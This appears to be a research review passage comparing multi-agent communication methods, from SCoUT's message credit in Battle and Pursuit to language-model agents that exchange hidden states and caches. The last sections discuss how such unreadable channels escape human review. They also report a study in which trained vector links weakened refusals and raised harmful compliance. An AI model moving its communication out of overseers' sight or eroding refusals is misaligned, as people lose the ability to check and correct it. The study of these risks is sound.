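| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Agent B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Agent C | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The affinity of two agents is the sum of the products of their shares. For A and B it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and for A and C it is 0.18. SCoUT adds the logarithm of A's affinity with each possible receiver to A's score for that receiver. This multiplies the receiver's chance of being picked by the affinity, before the chances are rescaled to add up to 1. If A's own scores for B and C are equal, A picks B about 80 percent of the time. A can still reach C if its own score for C is high enough.

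The groups stay the same for ten steps, so agents have time to learn whether a partnership is useful. After training, SCoUT drops the group assignments, and each agent chooses receivers on its own. In Battle with a hundred agents, 41 percent of messages went to members of the sender's group, compared with 10 percent for random groups. The groups therefore influenced who received messages, though most messages still went to other groups.

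SCoUT's central critic predicts one value per group instead of one per agent, so it has ten outputs for a hundred agents in Battle. Each agent's expected reward is the average of these values, weighted by its share in each group. If agent A's shares in groups 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 0.1, and the groups' values are 5 and 1, its expected reward is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The expected reward is the baseline for training the agent's policy.

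To find out whether a message helped, SCoUT removes it from the receiver's mailbox and rescales the weights of the remaining messages. A second critic estimates the value of the situation with and without the message, and the difference is the sender's credit. ATOC made a similar comparison, but only for the combined effect of communication in a group.

Suppose that three messages contain the numbers 1, 0 and 0, with attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The critic's estimates here are made up:

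| | Mailbox | Critic's estimate | Credit for the removed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three messages | 0.50 | 8.0 | – |
| Without the first | 0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| Without the second | 0.71 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| Without the third | 0.63 | 8.3 | −0.3 |

The first message gets positive credit, and the other two get negative credit because they diluted it. Their senders therefore learn to stay silent or send to someone else. The team's reward alone could not separate the effects of the three messages.

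Two messages that repeat each other may both get no credit, as can also happen when researchers silence agents one at a time. Vora and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture such interactions between messages. The credit is also only as accurate as the critic's estimates.

To choose between receivers, SCoUT compares the estimated value of the chosen link with the average over all the links the sender could have used. Training therefore still involves scores for pairs of agents, even though the team sends few messages. The output that picks a receiver has one value per teammate, so a trained network fits only one team size, a restriction that ExpoComm's networks do not have.

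### Battle with up to 100 agents a side

Vora and colleagues compared the systems in Battle, a MAgent game in which two equal teams fight on a grid for up to 200 steps. The team with more survivors wins. The opponents had learned beforehand using independent Q-learning (IDQN), without communication. Each learning team trained separately at the size shown:

| | 20 a side | 64 | 81 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
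| SCoUT, wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ExpoComm, one-peer, wins | 0% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| ExpoComm, static, wins | 0% | 0% | 60% | 65% |
| CommFormer, wins | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IDQN without messages, wins | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoUT, opponents eliminated | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| ExpoComm, one-peer, opponents eliminated | 11% | 94% | 72% | 75% |

In the largest battles, SCoUT and one-peer ExpoComm had similar win rates, but SCoUT won more decisively. It eliminated half the opponents in 31 steps on average, while ExpoComm took 101 steps in the 80 percent of games in which it did so. Vora and colleagues describe their system as scaling to hundreds of agents, but in Battle the team that learns to communicate has at most 100 of the 200 agents.

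Vora and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves. At the two largest sizes, they had to stop CommFormer's training early, after about half and a third of the planned steps, so its results there are weak evidence of how well it can play. Early stopping does not explain its failures with 20 and 64 agents.

ExpoComm's failure with 20 agents is particularly odd, because smaller teams should be easier to coordinate. Li and colleagues had also trained it on a 20-agent Battle, but under different conditions:

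| 20-agent Battle | Li and colleagues | Vora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 45 × 45 | 25 × 25 |
| View radius | 7 | 3 |
| Training steps | 5 million | 4 million |
| ExpoComm links per agent, or partners in rotation | 5, or 1 in the smallest budget | 7 |

The doubling rule gives an agent in a team of 20 five partners, at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Vora and colleagues set the number of partners to seven at every team size, which matches the rule only for 81 and 100 agents. The smaller view may also have made learning harder, and a team of 20 with shared weights gathers only a fifth as much experience per step as a team of 100. The tests do not show which of these differences mattered, so the 0 percent in the last row is weak evidence that ExpoComm is unsuited to small teams.

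The silent IDQN team's results are another reason for caution. It lost every game at every size, although its opponents had learned with the same basic method. ExpoComm also builds on IDQN in this game, while SCoUT uses PPO, a policy-gradient method. Part of SCoUT's lead may therefore come from its learning algorithm rather than from communication.

### Removing parts of SCoUT in Pursuit

The second game, Pursuit, shows more clearly which parts of SCoUT matter. Pursuers have to surround evaders that move at random, which takes four pursuers in the open, three at a wall and two in a corner. These are the average shares of evaders caught within 500 steps:

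| Pursuers and evaders | 20 and 8 | 40 and 16 | 60 and 24 | 80 and 32 | 100 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 94% | 93% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Without credit for single messages | 72% | 18% | 28% | 29% | 58% |
| Without groups | 57% | 10% | 14% | 37% | 41% |
| ExpoComm, one-peer | 86% | 58% | 62% | 72% | 69% |

SCoUT's performance fell sharply when Vora and colleagues replaced message-level credit with an ordinary estimate based on later rewards. This is good evidence that working out which message helped is a major difficulty in teams of 40 or more. The effect of the groups is less clear. Removing them also disabled the group-level critic, so the resulting drop could come from worse choices of receiver, a worse critic or both.

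The effect of team size is also hard to isolate because the maps grew more slowly than the teams. The largest game had more than twice as many pursuers per cell as the smallest. A crowded map makes it easier to surround an evader, which may be why both reduced versions of SCoUT did better with 100 pursuers than with 40.

The number of groups also matters. In a test of 16 settings for Battle with 64 agents, SCoUT did poorly with four groups, however long they lasted, and did best with eight groups that changed every ten steps, the settings Vora and colleagues used in the main experiment.

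The SCoUT experiments in both games lack a version that trains with the same PPO method and critic but never sends messages. Comparing SCoUT with that version would show how much of its 100 percent win rate in Battle, and of its 88 percent catch rate with 100 pursuers, depends on communication.

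## Language-model agents that exchange hidden states (from 2025)

In 2025, several research groups began to apply CommNet's idea to large language models, which are neural networks that predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Models that work as a team, for example as planner, critic and solver, normally send each other text. The new systems pass internal vectors instead. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, reviews eighteen works on the subject and describes them as a counterpart to systems such as CommNet, TarMAC and IC3Net.

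The agents in the older systems had to learn what to send from scratch. A language model already has informative hidden states from its training on text, so most of the new systems train only a small connection between models, or nothing.

### Activations and the key-value cache

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector that leaves a layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. "Activation" is a broader term for any intermediate value in the network.

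Inside each layer, tokens get information from earlier tokens through attention, much as TarMAC's agents get it from each other. Every token has a key, which works like TarMAC's signature, and a value, which works like the message content. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache holds entries for every token in every layer, so it grows with the text, whereas CommNet's hidden state has a fixed length.

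Text is slow because the sender has to generate it token by token and the receiver then has to process it. Liu also estimates that a token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can store more than 40,000. The figure for hidden states is storage capacity, not useful information, and a message usually has many tokens.

### One vector between two models

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) tested the simplest way to exchange hidden states. Model A processes its prompt up to layer 26. The hidden state of its last token replaces that of model B's last token at the same layer, and B continues processing to produce its answer. This needs no training. For models that represent information differently, they also fitted a linear map from A's hidden states to B's, using 3,072 general sentences.

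In one test, only A has the information that Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens, and B has to name the country she is in. In another, only A has tips about which company to invest in. Both agents were copies of the same Llama model, with 3 or 8 billion weights:

| Correct answers | No message | Text | One vector | B also gets A's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, 3 billion | 0% | 69% | 78% | 84% |
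| Countries, 8 billion | 2% | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| Investment, 3 billion | 38.6% | 74.3% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Investment, 8 billion | 54.3% | 85.7% | 95.7% | 100% |

B almost never found the country without a message, so the vector clearly gave it information it could not observe itself. The evidence that a vector works better than text is weaker, because the tests had only 100 and 70 questions and Ramesh and Li chose layer 26 because it did well on these same two games.

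They also ran seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning in which both models got the same question, so A had no private facts to pass on, only its own processing of the question. The untrained version beat a debate in text on five tests, tied on one and lost on school mathematics, where it scored 64 percent against 75. It used less than a quarter of the computation. The improvement of "up to 27.0%" in the paper's abstract is a relative gain, from 37 to 47 percent in formal logic.

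### Cache-to-Cache step by step

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, transfer a whole cache from one model to another, even if the two come from different developers. It works like this:

1. Both models process the same question, and each builds its own cache.
2. The system matches the receiver's tokens with the sender's, because the models may split words differently. It also pairs their layers, starting from the last.
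3. For each pair of layers, a small network called a fuser takes both caches and computes a correction.
4. A learned gate decides for each layer whether to use the correction.
5. The receiver adds the corrections to its own cache and generates its answer from the result.

If Cₙ is the receiver's cache at layer n, Sₙ the sender's matching cache and Fₙ the fuser, the new cache at a layer with an open gate is

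Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₙ).

Supervised training on 500,000 example conversations adjusts the fusers to make the receiver's predictions match the given answers, while the weights of both language models stay fixed.

The main experiment used a receiver with 0.6 billion weights, which answered 37.0 percent of questions correctly on its own. These are averages over four multiple-choice tests:

| Sender | Sender alone | With text | With cache | Time, text | Time, cache |
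|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 41.6% | 42.6% | 48.0% | 1.21 s | 0.35 s |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 32.4% | 42.4% | 46.6% | 0.72 s | 0.47 s |
| Qwen3 base, 4 billion | 2.6% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 5.69 s | 0.40 s |

(The last sender did so badly alone because it often ignored the instructions.)

The comparison is not quite fair to text. The prompt asked the sender for one sentence of background knowledge and told it not to give the answer, and the text version had no training comparable to the fusers'.

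Much of the gain also does not depend on using a different model as the sender. When Fu and colleagues trained the receiver alone on the same data, its average score rose from 37.0 to 41.5 percent. Fusing its cache with that of an identical copy raised the score to 46.4 percent, and using a different, 0.5-billion-parameter model as the sender raised it to 48.0 percent. The sender's own knowledge therefore accounts for only about 1.5 of the 11 points gained, which a comparison with only the untrained receiver would not have shown.

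### Four agents without training

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built teams of four agents from copies of one model. Their system, LatentMAS, runs a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver in sequence, and only the solver writes text. Each of the other three reasons for up to 80 steps by feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. A fixed matrix, computed once from the model's existing weights, converts each state into a suitable input.

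Each agent then passes its cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own. LatentMAS needs no training. *Agent Primitives* (2026) uses the same kind of transfer and renumbers the tokens' positions so that the combined cache forms one continuous sequence.

On nine tests in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming, Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6 percent higher for the team than for a single model. Over teams that exchange text, they report average gains of 2.8 percent when the agents work in sequence and 4.6 percent when three specialists report to a summariser. Their detailed results for the Qwen3 models show smaller average gains, about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points respectively. The efficiency gains are much clearer, as the teams finished about four times as fast and generated 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens.

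A further test separated the wordless reasoning from the exchange of caches, using a model with 8 billion weights:

| Accuracy | School mathematics | Programming | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and messages in text | 92.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Reasoning in text, caches as messages | 90.1% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Wordless reasoning, caches as messages | 93.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

Replacing text messages with caches slightly lowered accuracy on all three tests when the agents still reasoned in text. Exchanging caches therefore does not by itself explain the higher accuracy.

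### How the new systems differ from CommNet

*Think Before You Speak* (2026) comes closest to CommNet's averaging. Its system, CacheFuse, gives two models the same prompt and combines their caches by taking a weighted average of each pair of corresponding numbers. It uses the same weight, θ, for every pair and involves no training.

| | What agents share | How the receiver combines it | Training of the channel | Can the models differ? |
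|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | hidden state | average | mainly reinforcement learning | no |
| Single activation | one token's hidden state | replaces its own | none, or a supervised linear map | yes |
| Cache-to-Cache | cache | adds a learned correction | supervised | yes |
| LatentMAS | cache with wordless reasoning | places it before its own | none | only with layers of the same shape |
| CacheFuse | cache | weighted average | none | only with caches of the same shape |

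In CommNet, gradients from the receivers change what the senders compute. In Cache-to-Cache, gradients pass back through the receiver to the fuser but don't reach the sender, so the sender isn't trained to send more useful information. The other three systems in the table pass no gradients between agents. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) returns to the older approach and optimises the channel jointly with the agents' reasoning.

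CommNet's agents can use each other's hidden states because they trained together. Copies of one language model can do this too, but different models need some translation between their hidden states. Cache-to-Cache provides that translation, but the receiver still has to process the same text as the sender, so the method cannot replace sending a document that only the sender has. *Swarm Telepathy* (Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues, October 2026) removed this requirement for models from different families. Combined with a method for shrinking caches, its system was on average 40 percent more accurate than communicating in text and four times as fast.

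### The size of a cache

These systems save computation but send far more data. The smallest sender in the Cache-to-Cache experiment has 24 layers, and each layer stores two keys and two values of 64 numbers for every token. That makes 24 × 4 × 64 = 6,144 numbers per token, or 12,288 bytes at 16 bits each. In one test, the average question had 170 tokens, so the cache took about 2.1 million bytes. The text message it replaced had 80 tokens, which fit into about 180 bytes, so the cache was almost 12,000 times as large.

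This takes little time when both models run on the same chip, as they did in that experiment. Liu points out that over a network, a transfer is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes to set up the transfer, send the data, and convert and insert them. Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds per question and text took 1,596, a saving of 1.15 seconds. Sending 2.1 million bytes would take longer than that on a connection slower than about 15 megabits per second.

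Larger models store more data per token, about 164,000 bytes for the 14-billion-parameter model in the LatentMAS experiments. Zou and colleagues report that their agents generate 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens, but they don't count the bytes that the agents transfer. Liu describes a compression method that makes caches five to six times smaller with negligible loss of accuracy, but the compressed cache in the example would still be about 2,000 times the size of the text.

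### Larger teams

The experiments described so far use two to four agents, so they hardly test whether the crowding seen with CommNet returns. The most relevant results come from Fu and colleagues, who gave one receiver two senders. The receiver scored 60.7 percent on a general knowledge test with the first sender, 46.1 percent with the second and 64.6 percent with both, without any extra training. In a second design, where all senders translate their caches into one common format, adding a weaker sender to a stronger one changed the scores of two receivers by −0.2 and +0.6 points. The weaker sender may have had little to add, or its contribution may have been lost when the caches were combined.

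The common format reduces the number of components needed. Ten models that all communicate directly with each other need 90 fusers, one for each direction in each pair. With a common format, they need ten translators into it and ten fusers out of it, although Fu and colleagues still learn a separate gate for each pair.

Whether crowding returns probably depends on how the receiver combines the caches it receives. Averaging them into one would dilute each sender's contribution, as in CommNet. Concatenating them avoids this, but softmax attention then has to pick out the relevant entries from a much larger set. Memory is also a limit. If a hundred agents each contributed 1,000 tokens, the last agent in a LatentMAS team using the 14-billion-parameter model would hold a cache of about 16 gigabytes.

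Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, try to send each agent only what concerns it. Their system joins the hidden states of all agents and separates them into factors with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input. Each factor goes only to the agents whose states depend on it. Zheng and colleagues prove that factors shared by two agents can be told apart from private ones, assuming among other things that the hidden states preserve all information about the factors. Like G2ANet and MAGIC, the system must collect every agent's state in one place.

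Long chains of agents may accumulate errors. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) had agents use text to update a set of values over twelve steps. A chain of twelve agents accumulated nearly twice as much error as designs in which four agents worked on each step and the system combined their answers. LatentMAS's main arrangement is also a chain, but nobody seems to have tested it at that length.

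### What people can read

Liu calls readability the decisive advantage of text. Without special tools, people can read a conversation between agents to find mistakes, check safety or settle who was responsible for a decision, but they cannot make sense of a list of activations.

However, readable text can leave out alternatives the model evaluated and how certain it was, and a fluent explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Ramesh and Li argue that there is a basic trade-off between preserving information and making it interpretable. They suggest that researchers could translate an activation by observing what a receiving model infers from it.

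Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode", in which each agent reasons in vectors and also writes a text from the same context. On 100 mathematics problems, the text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the team's answer was right, and wrong in 18 of the 20 cases where the team's answer was wrong. They conclude that the text is a reliable probe. But an agent may well get a hard problem wrong both in text and in vectors without the text describing the vectors. To show that the text reveals what the vectors contain, researchers would have to change the vectors and check whether the text changes accordingly.

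There is already evidence that the channel itself can affect safety. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, connected small language models with links that convert one model's hidden states into inputs for the next. They trained only the links, with supervised learning on harmless tasks, and measured how far the teams complied with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 100:

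| Text → hidden states | Harmful compliance | Mathematics | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 → 31.1 | 51.5% → 65.3% | 2.65 → 1.96 |
| Chain of three | 3.2 → 31.7 | 58.3% → 59.5% | 2.30 → 1.84 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 → 20.8 | 80.6% → 76.8% | 8.44 → 3.34 |

The teams became faster, and two of the three became better at mathematics, but all three complied more with harmful requests. In the two-agent team, the probability that the receiver began its reply to such a request with a refusal fell from 0.84 with text to 0.29 with hidden states. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded answering but did not reward the links for preserving refusals. The text teams had no comparable training, so the cause may be how the links were trained rather than the use of vectors itself. Testing each model separately would not have revealed the problem, because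 the models had not changed. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to repair deliberately compromised links, which greatly reduced harmful compliance without changing the models.

Fu and colleagues list privacy as a possible benefit of sending caches without text, but *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that hidden states may contain sensitive information even if people cannot read them.

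The case for hidden states is strongest when speed matters, the models are compatible and nobody needs to see the intermediate messages. Liu recommends text when people have to review the exchange or the agents belong to different organisations. When both speed and oversight matter, Liu suggests sending a short readable statement alongside the vectors. Combining text and hidden states may also improve performance. On school mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues' receiver scored 61.2 percent with text, 62.6 percent with a cache and 78.0 percent with both.
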